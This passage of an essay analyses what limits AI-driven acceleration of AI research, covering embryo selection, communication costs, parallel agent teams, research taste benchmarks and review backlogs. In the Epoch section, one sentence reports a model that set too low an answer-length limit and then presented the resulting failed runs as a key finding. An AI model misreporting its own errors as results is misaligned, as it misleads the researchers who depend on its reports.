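Bostrom's comparison with the eyes works for a device that only delivers information, but it is less convincing for one that does part of the thinking, because that device would add processing capacity as well as a faster connection. The two halves of the brain exchange signals through roughly 200 million nerve fibres without first putting them into words or pictures. A computer with a similar connection might, for example, let a researcher keep twenty experimental results in mind instead of four. A screen can display all twenty, but the researcher still has to look at them a few at a time.

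Nobody has built anything close to it. Current speech implants only send signals out of the brain, and they have hundreds of electrodes, not millions. Even reading silent thought in words is unreliable. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) reports that decoders with a large vocabulary got 26 to 54 per cent of the words wrong. For now, Bostrom's argument fits the evidence better.

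### Embryo selection

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A clinic can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a score that predicts a trait such as intelligence. If the couple picks the embryo with the highest score out of $n$, the expected gain in IQ over a random choice is roughly

$$G = i_n \times 15 \times \sqrt{\frac{v}{2}}$$

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population, and $v$ is the share of the variation in IQ that the score can predict. The formula divides by 2 because siblings differ less than strangers do. The factor $i_n$ is how far the best of $n$ embryos lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

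Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated a maximum gain of about 4 IQ points from choosing the better of two embryos, 11.5 from the best of ten and 19 from the best of a hundred. These figures match the formula if the score predicts half of the variation in IQ. The writer Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used genetic data to estimate that common DNA variants could explain about a third of the variation, which lowers the maximum for ten embryos to 9 points. The scores that existed in 2016 predicted far less, and the same analysis estimated a gain of only about 3 points from them. All these figures assume that the chosen embryo leads to a birth, which often doesn't happen.

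According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, the company Genomic Prediction announced in 2021 the first baby selected as an embryo using a score that combines many genes. A child born around then won't start a research career until the 2040s. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection by itself to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years.

They saw more potential in selecting embryos repeatedly in the laboratory. If scientists could grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, they could breed several generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. The gains could be much larger, but the last embryo would still need about twenty years to become a researcher.

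### Human and machine improvement cycles

AI companies release new models every few months. A company that released one every six months would release forty in the twenty years it takes an embryo to become a researcher. If each model helped to build the next, this process would have repeated forty times before a person selected as an embryo contributed anything.

The gap between human and machine improvement is large even with brain implants. Card and colleagues report data up to 678 days after one man's implant surgery. His speed in daily use rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50, largely because he learned to mouth words silently. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, would have grown about 36-fold in 678 days if it doubled every 131 days. Words per minute and task length are different quantities, so this compares the pace of improvement and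 is weak evidence of how much intelligence the man or the AI gained.

In the same study, without further surgery, the team replaced the software that decodes the man's speech and cursor movements. The new cursor software cut the time he needed to gain control each day from 2 minutes to 0.8. Once someone has an implant, its software can therefore improve as quickly as other software. If an implant ever did some of a person's thinking, each update might raise that person's ability, and the human cycle of improvement could be as short as the machine one.

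A drug or training method that greatly improved adults' judgment would also narrow the gap, especially if people could build on its results within months. A slowdown in AI would do the same if each new model took many years. Faster biological research would help less with embryo selection, because better genetic scores don't make children grow up sooner.

The comparison also depends on what counts as human ability. Engelbart treated people and their tools as one system, and by that standard researchers become more capable with every new model. But the machine is the part of that system that improves every few months. A company that needs more human judgment within a year will probably get it sooner by hiring people, or by giving its researchers fewer things to judge, than by trying to raise its researchers' own ability.

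## The cost of communication and of working in parallel

When a laboratory hires more people or starts more agents, its output usually grows more slowly than its number of workers. Workers spend time telling each other what they are doing, wait for each other's results, and sometimes duplicate each other's work.

### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project from people who are already busy with it, and each one adds to the number of pairs who may need to talk. In a group of $n$ people, the number of pairs is

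$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a group ten times as large has 110 times as many links.

Suppose every pair of people in a group talks for 15 minutes a week. In a group of ten, each person spends just over two hours of a 40-hour week talking. In a group of 100, each spends almost 25. The total hours left for other work peak at about 80 people, so a group of 100 gets less done than a group of 80. In a group of 161, talking takes up everyone's full 40 hours.

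Large organisations avoid this with hierarchy. If the 100 people form ten teams of ten and only the team leads talk to other teams, there are 450 links within teams and 45 between leads. The total of 495 is a tenth of the original number. This works if the design is modular, meaning its parts affect each other only in a few agreed ways, so a team can change its own part without asking anyone. It works less well in AI research when a change to the training data alters the effect of another team's change to the model. The leads can also become a bottleneck.

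Groups of AI agents face similar costs. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that a group's token use grew with the square of its size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested 1 to 32 agents building web applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. This is weak evidence that eight is the best number, because an agent can also use fewer tokens by doing less.

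### Duplication loss in numbers

Researchers can make each other less productive even if they never talk. Several may try the same obvious idea, and latecomers have to choose from less promising experiments. The exponent $\lambda$ in Jones's law sums up these losses. With $\lambda = 0.5$, doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by only $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41. Some forecasters assume $\lambda = 0.7$ instead.

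| Increase in researchers | Output at λ = 0.5 | Output at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 5 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 25 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 126 times |

The choice matters most for AI, because a company can add a thousand times as many AI workers much more easily than human ones. The loss comes from adding workers, not from speeding them up. If all of a laboratory's researchers and experiments ran 100 times as fast, it would do the same work in a hundredth of the time, with no extra duplication.

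### Epoch AI's argument about parallel research

Under Jones's law, for any $\lambda$ above zero, progress can be arbitrarily fast given enough researchers. Trammell (2026), Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. Trammell's example is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, probably in several rounds.

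Twice as many workers and machines can make at least twice as many robots by doing the same thing twice. But two research teams that make the same discovery have made only one. Extra researchers help only if a laboratory can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". In its simplest form, the model is

$$E = \min(L, P)$$

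where $E$ is effective research effort, $L$ is the number of researchers, and $P$ is the number who can usefully work at once.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI researchers and could make good use of 10,000. The number it runs grows tenfold a year, but the number it can use grows only threefold. After one year it has 10,000 researchers and could use 30,000, so all of them are still useful. After two years it has 100,000 but can use only 90,000. From then on, its useful research effort grows threefold a year instead of tenfold.

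Once AI does all the research, the outcome depends on how fast $P$ grows. If $P$ grows as fast as the number of researchers, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If it grows more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If $P$ grows only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

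The weakest premise is that $P$ will fall behind. At any moment there must be some limit on how many workers can usefully work in parallel, but the argument doesn't show that AI research is close to it. Trammell thinks that parallelization technology has usually kept up, and says that hardly anyone has studied the question. AI could also help improve this technology.

$P$ can change abruptly within a single project. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a project at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the core of the Linux operating system was a single large task. The agents all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents were little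 better than one. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handle only the rest. Each agent then found different bugs, and all 16 were useful again.

### What experiments with groups of agents found

Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They assigned as many as 100 agents to each of 12 tasks for 12 hours. The tasks ranged from speeding up code for graphics chips to writing formal proofs. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted.

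When the agents worked independently, 20 of them already achieved 60 to 94 per cent of the improvement that about 100 brought. If scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ attempts is

$$V(N) = \mu + \sigma a_N$$

where $a_N$ is the factor from the embryo-selection formula, which rises from 1.54 for ten attempts to 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. For large $N$, $a_N$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is slower than any power of $N$. A fixed $\lambda$ would therefore overstate what very large numbers of independent attempts can add.

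Agents did better in small teams that shared a forum than they did alone. With 100 agents in total, ten teams of ten scored 27 per cent higher on average than agents working alone. On one proof-writing task, the best of 100 lone agents scored 19 out of 100, while the best team scored 54.8. But a single team of 100 did worse than a team of 64 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried both, and ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent. Agents often copied a teammate's best solution within minutes, which spreads a good idea but leaves fewer agents looking for a different one. The forum may have caused part of the drop, since in the largest teams its index listed only new and unread posts. The results for large teams are also less certain because each size had at most five runs per task.

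How much a group of agents helps depends on how easily the task can be divided. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 arrangements of agents with equal computing budgets. Compared with a single agent, groups ranged from 81 per cent better on financial analysis to 70 per cent worse on planning tasks where each step depended on earlier ones. A single agent can use everything it has read, while agents in a group have to compress that information into messages. *Silo-Bench* (2026) measured the resulting loss in performance by dividing the information for each problem among several agents. The success rate of two agents was 15 to 49 per cent lower than that of a single agent with all the information, and the success rate of 50 agents was 80 to 100 per cent lower on the harder problems.

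Better organisation can recover some of the loss. Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* how the software company Cursor first had 20 equal agents claim tasks in a shared file. The agents spent most of their time waiting for access to the file and got about as much done as two or three agents would have, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.4. Cursor then had some agents plan tasks and others carry them out. This allowed hundreds of agents to work on the same project, and they wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week.

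In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) used one agent to assign experiments to the others. On a task of making a small program run faster, 15 workers took 15 hours to match the result that one worker reached in 98. This 6.6-fold speedup is equivalent to a $\lambda$ of about 0.7. The coordinating agent used less than 0.6 per cent of all tokens in the runs analysed. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues put a manager in charge of their teams, the teams did worse on all three reported tasks than agents working alone. Workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. Whether a coordinator helps may depend on the model and on how it receives the results, but neither experiment settles that.

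Results on training AI models are also mixed. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, had agents improve the training of a small language model. Four independent agents did no better than one at the same total cost, though they probably finished sooner. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent had its own robot and tested its own idea for training it. Adding pairs of agents and robots greatly shortened the time it took to find a reliable method.

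Most of these experiments relied on an automatic score. When no program can pick the best of a hundred results, someone has to compare them, which makes extra agents less valuable.

### When explaining a task takes longer than doing it

People and machines also have to spend time communicating with each other. Suppose a researcher wants to remove the faulty runs from a graph. Doing this alone takes ten minutes, because the researcher remembers which runs crashed and which one looks odd but is genuine. An agent doesn't have this information, so the researcher spends 18 minutes writing it down and another minute answering a question and looking at the new graph. Delegating the job therefore takes the researcher 19 minutes instead of ten.

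More generally, if a task would take a person $D$ minutes, delegating it takes

$$T = a + bD$$

minutes of the person's time. Here $a$ is the time needed to explain the background, and $b$ is the extra explaining and checking for each minute of work. Delegation saves time when $D$ is greater than $a/(1-b)$. With $a = 18$ and $b = 0.1$, this happens at 20 minutes.

| Time to do the task alone | Time to delegate it | Speedup for the person |
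|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 19 minutes | 0.5 times |
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 time |
| 1 hour | 24 minutes | 2.5 times |
| 8 hours | 1 hour 6 minutes | 7.3 times |
| 40 hours | 4 hours 18 minutes | 9.3 times |

The time spent explaining the background matters less as tasks get longer, but the speedup can't exceed 10 as long as every hour of work requires six minutes of explaining and checking. Long tasks may require more than six minutes per hour, because they involve more choices that the researcher would normally make without noticing. At 30 minutes per hour, delegating a 40-hour task only doubles the researcher's speed. Reusing an explanation makes shorter tasks worth delegating. If the same background serves ten tasks, explaining it takes 1.8 minutes per task, and delegation starts to save time at two minutes of work instead of 20.

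Some knowledge is hard to explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a researcher may recognise a suspicious training curve without being able to say why it looks wrong. One alternative to explaining is to give the agent a test that detects its mistakes. Carlini's agents wrote 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, while he spent most of his own effort on the agents' working environment, including the tests. He found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem.

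Misunderstandings also waste more time in long tasks. A researcher finds out almost at once if an agent has misunderstood a ten-minute job, but a misunderstanding about a week-long experiment may set the project back a week.

Over a long project, people and agents can lose track of what the other knows. Each of Carlini's sessions started with no memory of earlier ones, so he told the agents to keep notes on their progress. But giving agents their full history can make them perform worse. Tan and colleagues found that agents made smaller and smaller changes as their history grew. In one test, a team of four agents that had stopped making much progress improved its solution by another 1.4 per cent with its history intact. When it restarted with only the best solution so far, it gained 9.2 per cent at about 60 per cent of the cost. People still need to know what failed and why, so a laboratory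 may have to keep records that its staff can see but its agents can't.

### How copies of one model differ from people

Several kinds of overhead that Brooks described in teams of people are much smaller for copies of an AI model. A new copy has the same training as the others and can start with the same information, so nobody has to spend months teaching it. Copies can also share code and experiment logs directly.

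Machines also read much faster than people. A person who did nothing but read could get through 114,000 words in an eight-hour day, enough to keep up with 114 colleagues who each wrote 1,000 words a day. An agent that read 100 times as fast could keep up with 11,400. But the total amount of reading still grows with the square of the group's size, so faster reading allows larger groups without removing the limit. Trammell similarly expects that switching from human to machine researchers will bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together.

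Copies also tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Zhang and colleagues describe two agents in an earlier system that added the same feature to the same program and got the same score. The agents then overlapped on the next feature too, although one had posted a note claiming it. But Trammell expects that further training will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

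These advantages apply to communication between machines, but a thousand copies that coordinate perfectly still have to explain their results to the people who direct them.

### Improvements that organisations share

Communication between organisations can strengthen the loop as well. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that shared methods and results let more people work in parallel without repeating each other's work. Progress can then accelerate even while each improvement takes more effort than the last.

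Burtsev extends the reproduction number, which measures whether small gains grow or fade, to several organisations. Each organisation has its own reproduction number, and other numbers measure how much a gain in one organisation helps research in another, for example through publications, shared software or staff who change jobs.

Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8. On its own, a gain of 1 in the first laboratory shrinks to 0.8 after one cycle and 0.64 after two. Now suppose that a gain of 1 in either laboratory also produces a gain of 0.3 in the other. After one cycle, the first laboratory has 0.8 and the second 0.3, a total of 1.1. After two, they have 0.73 and 0.48, a total of 1.21. The combined gain grows by 10 per cent per cycle, although neither laboratory could sustain it alone. In matrix form,

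$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho(K) = 1.1$$

where $\rho(K)$, the spectral radius, is the factor by which the combined gain grows per cycle in the long run. The network amplifies small gains if $\rho(K)$ is above 1, even if every organisation's own number is below 1.

Nobody has measured these transfers between AI companies, and the values in Burtsev's scenarios are illustrative. In one scenario, three laboratories that share a great deal go from general AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three that share little take 6.1 years, despite putting in 25 per cent more research effort.

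Leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret, which weakens the transfer of knowledge between them and probably makes them repeat each other's work. Replacing researchers with AI could weaken it further, because fewer people would carry knowledge to new employers. Trammell sees an advantage in this, because researchers would no longer leave to start competitors, and in some growth models that speeds up progress a great deal. But in Burtsev's model, replacing the researchers would close one of the channels through which gains spread.

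## Choosing what to work on

Somebody has to decide which problems a group of agents works on, however well the group shares its results. This direction-setting also includes choosing which results to pursue and when to stop. Carrying out a task begins once someone has set the goal.

Anthropic describes how people take on more of the choice of what to work on as their careers progress. A new employee fixes a broken export button, later finds out why a network slows down under heavy load, and at the most senior level decides what a team should build next quarter. By mid-2026, Claude still needed people to give it a goal but no longer needed them to supply the method, and large gaps remained in its ability to choose goals.

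Researchers often call the skill behind good choices "research taste". *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI described hypotheses and planning as vital, though these seemed to take relatively little of a project's time. By Amdahl's law, even a small part of the work can limit the overall speed once machines have sped up everything else.

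### Why human effort might grow with the task

*The Novelty Bottleneck* argues in detail that people will still be needed to make these choices. It treats a task as a series of $E$ decisions. The agent can guess what the person wants for most of them, but the person has to specify the remaining fraction $\nu$. These decisions are "novel" in the sense that the agent can't predict them, even if other people have faced the same choice before. For example, an agent can guess that a researcher wants labels on a graph, but perhaps not whether the researcher would give up a point of accuracy for a model that costs half as much to run.

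Human effort $H$ is then

$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E$$

where $c_v$, $c_c$ and $c_d$ are the effort per decision that goes into checking the agent's output, correcting its errors and dividing the task into pieces. If these numbers stay the same, a task twice as large takes twice as much human effort.

The paper's simulations, which leave out the effort of dividing up the task, include two agents with $\nu = 0.3$. The better one makes fewer mistakes and catches 80 per cent of those it does make. For a task of 1,000 decisions, with the effort of specifying one decision as the unit, the assumptions imply:

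| Human effort | Ordinary agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying what the person wants | 300 | 300 |
| Checking | 50 | 20 |
| Correcting errors | 490 | 39 |
| Total | 840 | 359 |

The better agent more than halves the person's work, but improving how it carries out decisions cannot reduce the total below 300. Going below 300 requires a lower $\nu$, which means an agent that knows more about what the person wants.

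The proportional growth follows from the assumptions, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". The assumption most open to doubt is that $\nu$ stays constant during a task. If an agent learned from each answer, so that the chance of needing help at decision number $t$ fell as $1/t$, a task of 1,000 decisions would need about 7.5 human answers, and a task of 10,000 decisions would need fewer than 10. The paper describes this as the most likely way for its conclusion to fail, but says no current system learns like that.

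A single instruction can also settle many decisions. Asking an agent to use $10,000 to build an app that earns $100,000 a year takes one sentence, however large the app is. *The Novelty Bottleneck* argues, however, that people discover some of their preferences only when they see a proposal. For example, they may not know whether they would accept an app that is barely legal, or one that collapses after six months, until it is proposed. This objection is plausible for products. In AI research, it applies to choices such as how much safety to trade for capability, but much less to making a training program run faster.

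The paper also gives errors as a reason that human effort grows with the size of a task. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37 per cent of the time. To keep the chance of success between interventions at 80 per cent, a person has to step in every 22 steps, or every 223 steps if each step is 99.9 per cent reliable. The paper says that going from 99 to 99.9 per cent takes about as much engineering as going from 90 to 99, and treats the resulting reduction in human effort as slow. But by its own formula, each such improvement cuts the number of interventions about tenfold. Human effort can therefore be proportional to the size of a task and still fall very quickly from one model to the next.

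*The Novelty Bottleneck* also concedes that progress could be fast in calendar time. When each insight depends on the one before, a faster thinker can speed up the work even though more agents can't. A machine that thought 100 times as fast as a person would do a year of that person's thinking in less than four days. The paper argues that novel decisions have to be made one after another, but it only assumes that people have to make them. If machines could make them, human abilities would no longer limit the loop.

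### Anthropic's test of the next step

Anthropic has tested its models on small choices of direction. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers and Claude investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed each model only the work up to that moment, and asked it to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and its best of April 2026 won 64 per cent.

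This doesn't show that the model has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. An equally skilled colleague would probably have won most of those comparisons too. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. That result is skewed the other way, since an equally skilled colleague would rarely beat a strong move.

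A fair comparison would use moments picked at random, or have other researchers face the same moments as the models. As a rough calculation from the two results, a model that won 64 per cent of the time after a poor human choice and 20 per cent after a strong one would win half of all comparisons only if researchers chose poorly at 68 per cent of moments. Anthropic's researchers probably choose poorly less often than that.

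The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence of improvement, because both models were tested on the same moments. There were only 129 of these, so each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The models have probably improved, but it is hard to say by how much. The second set of moments also gives some reassurance that the judge, itself a Claude, was not simply favouring Claude's suggestions, since it would then have preferred them there as well.

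### When people choose the problem and the score

Anthropic's weak-supervision project gave agents a much longer series of choices. The agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap between a weak model and a strong model at its best, while two people closed 23 per cent. For example, if the weak model alone had scored 60 points and the strong model's best score was 80, the people would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

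The agents shared their findings with each other. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing. Two people working for about a week put in perhaps 80 hours, so the agents may have won by trying more ideas rather than better ones. This matters little for the speed of the loop as long as agent hours are cheap.

More importantly, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. When a program can calculate the score, agents can run one experiment after another without asking anyone. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and the agents couldn't have learned that from a score that only covered the experiment's own models. People were left to decide whether a high score would be worth having.

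Sherburn's benchmark, TasteVal, tests how well models choose experiments for a given problem. It has eight problems typical of AI research. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results. The same coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so programming skill makes no difference. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

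A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing counts as having twice the expert's experimental taste. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human attempt. For the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

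The models' final scores have not accelerated in this way and have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The two measures can diverge when the last few points take the most computing. If an expert has to double the computing to get from 90 points to 92, a model that does slightly better than before can count as twice as efficient. The three-month doubling time therefore measures how much computing better choices save, and is a poor guide to how fast the models' discoveries are improving.

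Agents did much worse when they also had to come up with the central idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each to invent a training method. The test compared their results with a recent human invention, unknown to both models, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of that method's gains, adjusted for slower training, apparently by reusing older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

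Part of the difficulty seems to have been judging when to abandon an approach. Both models kept repeating nearly identical training runs without making progress, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. A newer model, Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in its training data. It began to build that method, which was known to work, but gave up after several negative experiments.

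Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the original paper, so trouble choosing a direction can't be the whole explanation. The test covers only one invention, and its main result comes from older models than the one that beat the experts on TasteVal. Still, the contrast fits the rest of the evidence, in which models choose well among experiments on a problem that people have framed, but less well when they have to find the promising idea themselves.

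### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tried to hand its own staff's work to AI. In the first round, held in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had one attempt per task, no human help, and about as much background information as a new employee would have.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models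 it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models tested in the November round met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models in the October round did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on open-ended ones, such as designing informative experiments and interpreting results. This is a serious weakness in choosing what to work on, because anyone who misreads one experiment is likely to choose the next one badly.

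The standard is strict, since work that meets 95 per cent of the criteria still fails. The selection of tasks also counts against the models. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step. In a human-machine loop, a person could have spotted the answer limit in a minute and restarted the experiment. The tests are therefore stronger evidence that models still need some direction than that they need a lot.

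### Designing a study and choosing its question

A political science test separates choosing a question from choosing a method. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, each with an important question and a design that could answer it. Graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar in the field, without knowing which were which.

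GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time, but almost all the leading models released since January 2026 produced better designs than he did. The graders still found the models' questions substantially less valuable than his. The comparison favours Snyder, because his highly cited papers are among the best of a long career, while the models' proposals were whatever they produced in 15 attempts each.

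The human graders also did not consistently agree on which questions were good. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question may not be a meaningful target in such a field, or that people may value some questions because a person asked them. AI research has clearer goals, such as a lower error rate or a cheaper model, so its experts may agree more often. If they don't, a model has little to learn from their choices, and there is less reason to think those choices are good.

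### Whether progress needs much taste

Anthropic gives two replies to the argument that people will keep the most important part of research, choosing what to work on. The first is that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is already good at that. The second is that even if models never learn to choose good research directions, people who spend their time choosing them can guide far more work than before.

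Running more experiments can partly make up for poor choices. If one in five of an expert's ideas works and one in fifty of an agent's does, the agent can find as many good ideas by trying ten times as many. TasteVal uses the same tradeoff to score taste, measuring it by how much computing it saves. Trying more ideas works for small experiments that can be scored automatically, but it doesn't help decide what goes into a training run so large that the company can't afford to repeat it.

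Incremental work also involves more choosing than the reply suggests. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue, so someone has to turn most of them down. Faster incremental work also exhausts a big idea sooner. Suppose an idea like the Transformer supports ten years of improvements at the old pace. Agents that work ten times as fast would get through them in a year, and progress would then depend on how soon somebody finds the next big idea. The reply is therefore convincing about the next year or two, but weaker as a forecast of sustained acceleration.

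### Whether models will learn it

Anthropic also replies that taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. The results on choosing next steps, on TasteVal and on designing political studies all support this for choices within a given problem. In each case, models were clearly worse than the human standard at first and later matched or exceeded it, though the standard in Anthropic's test was a set of human mistakes.

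Choosing the problem could be harder to learn. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and observed that AI systems improve themselves most where a reliable signal, such as a proof checker, shows what counts as better. They divided setting a direction into two problems, first choosing what is worth evaluating and then verifying it. Better ways of checking results help with verification, but not with choosing which results are worth producing.

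A model can learn from thousands of small experiments in a week, but it may take years to tell whether a research programme was a good idea. Companies could train models on records of old projects and their results, although those records contain little about projects that nobody started. Models will therefore probably learn to choose good experiments before they learn to choose good research programmes. No published test yet measures how well models choose research programmes in AI.

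An AI company could test how well people and models choose research problems by giving groups of similar agents the same computing budget for several months. Leading researchers would choose the problems for one group, a model would choose them for another, and a third group would work on plausible proposals drawn at random. The company would repeat the trial with each new model.

| Result | Explanation it favours |
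|---|---|
| All three groups make similar progress | Most progress needs little taste |
| The researchers' problems lead to more progress, but their lead shrinks with each new model | Taste is a skill that models learn |
| The researchers keep their lead | Direction-setting is a lasting human bottleneck |

A trial of a few months would favour problems that produce results quickly, so similar progress in all three groups wouldn't show whether taste matters over five years. The company could also record how many minutes of human direction each project takes. If *The Novelty Bottleneck* is right, projects twice as large will need about twice as many minutes with any given model, though newer models will need fewer minutes for a project of the same size. If agents start to learn during a project, the minutes will level off as projects get longer.

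## Checking what machines produce

After people choose a problem and agents work on it, someone or something has to verify that the result is correct and does what people wanted. Verification used to be a small part of the job. Suppose an engineer needed four hours to write a change to a program, and a colleague needed 30 minutes to review it. Review was then a ninth of the human work. If an agent writes the change from instructions that take ten minutes to give, the same 30-minute review is three quarters of the human work and becomes the bottleneck.

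In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote most of it. Anthropic warns that this figure overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. But quantity matters a lot to reviewers, who have to check the useless lines as well as the useful ones.

### When changes arrive faster than reviewers clear them

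Suppose five reviewers each spend five hours a day on reviews, and a careful review takes 30 minutes. Together they clear 50 changes a day. If $a$ changes arrive per day and the reviewers can clear $r$, then whenever $a$ is larger than $r$ the backlog after $t$ days is

$$B = (a - r)\,t$$

If 80 changes arrive each day and reviewers can check 50, a backlog of 600 builds up in 20 working days. A change submitted then waits 12 working days to reach a reviewer. A project that needs three such changes in sequence spends at least 36 working days waiting. The backlog grows without limit even if arrivals exceed capacity by only one change a day.

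Long waits begin before the reviewers reach their limit, because changes arrive irregularly. If arrivals and review times vary randomly, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 45 minutes of working time at 45 changes a day and almost a full day at 49.

| Changes per day | Backlog after 20 working days | Time per change if the five reviewers read them all | Share that must skip human review to keep reviews careful |
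|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | no lasting backlog | 38 minutes | none |
| 80 | 600 | 19 minutes | 38% |
| 320 | 5,400 | under 5 minutes | 84% |

The team can review less closely, automate some reviews or produce less. Hiring more reviewers helps only up to a point, since carefully reviewing 320 changes a day would take 32 people. Producing less may sacrifice the least when the extra changes have little value, but it gives up some of the speed the agents were supposed to bring.

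### What automated review leaves to people

Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, though the company gives no figure for the backlog. It added an automated reviewer, a version of Claude, that checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the change is merged. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service.

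Those bugs had already got past the company's engineers and existing checks, so the result is good evidence for adding a machine reviewer to catch errors that people miss. It is much weaker evidence for removing human reviewers. A study of past incidents contains no bugs that people caught in time, so it can't show how many of those the machine would have missed. The other two thirds of the incident bugs would still have reached users. The finding also excludes false alarms, which take up people's time.

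Even if a reviewer caught every bug, a change could still solve the wrong problem or make later changes harder. Anthropic thinks that, for now, people are better than machines at judging which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

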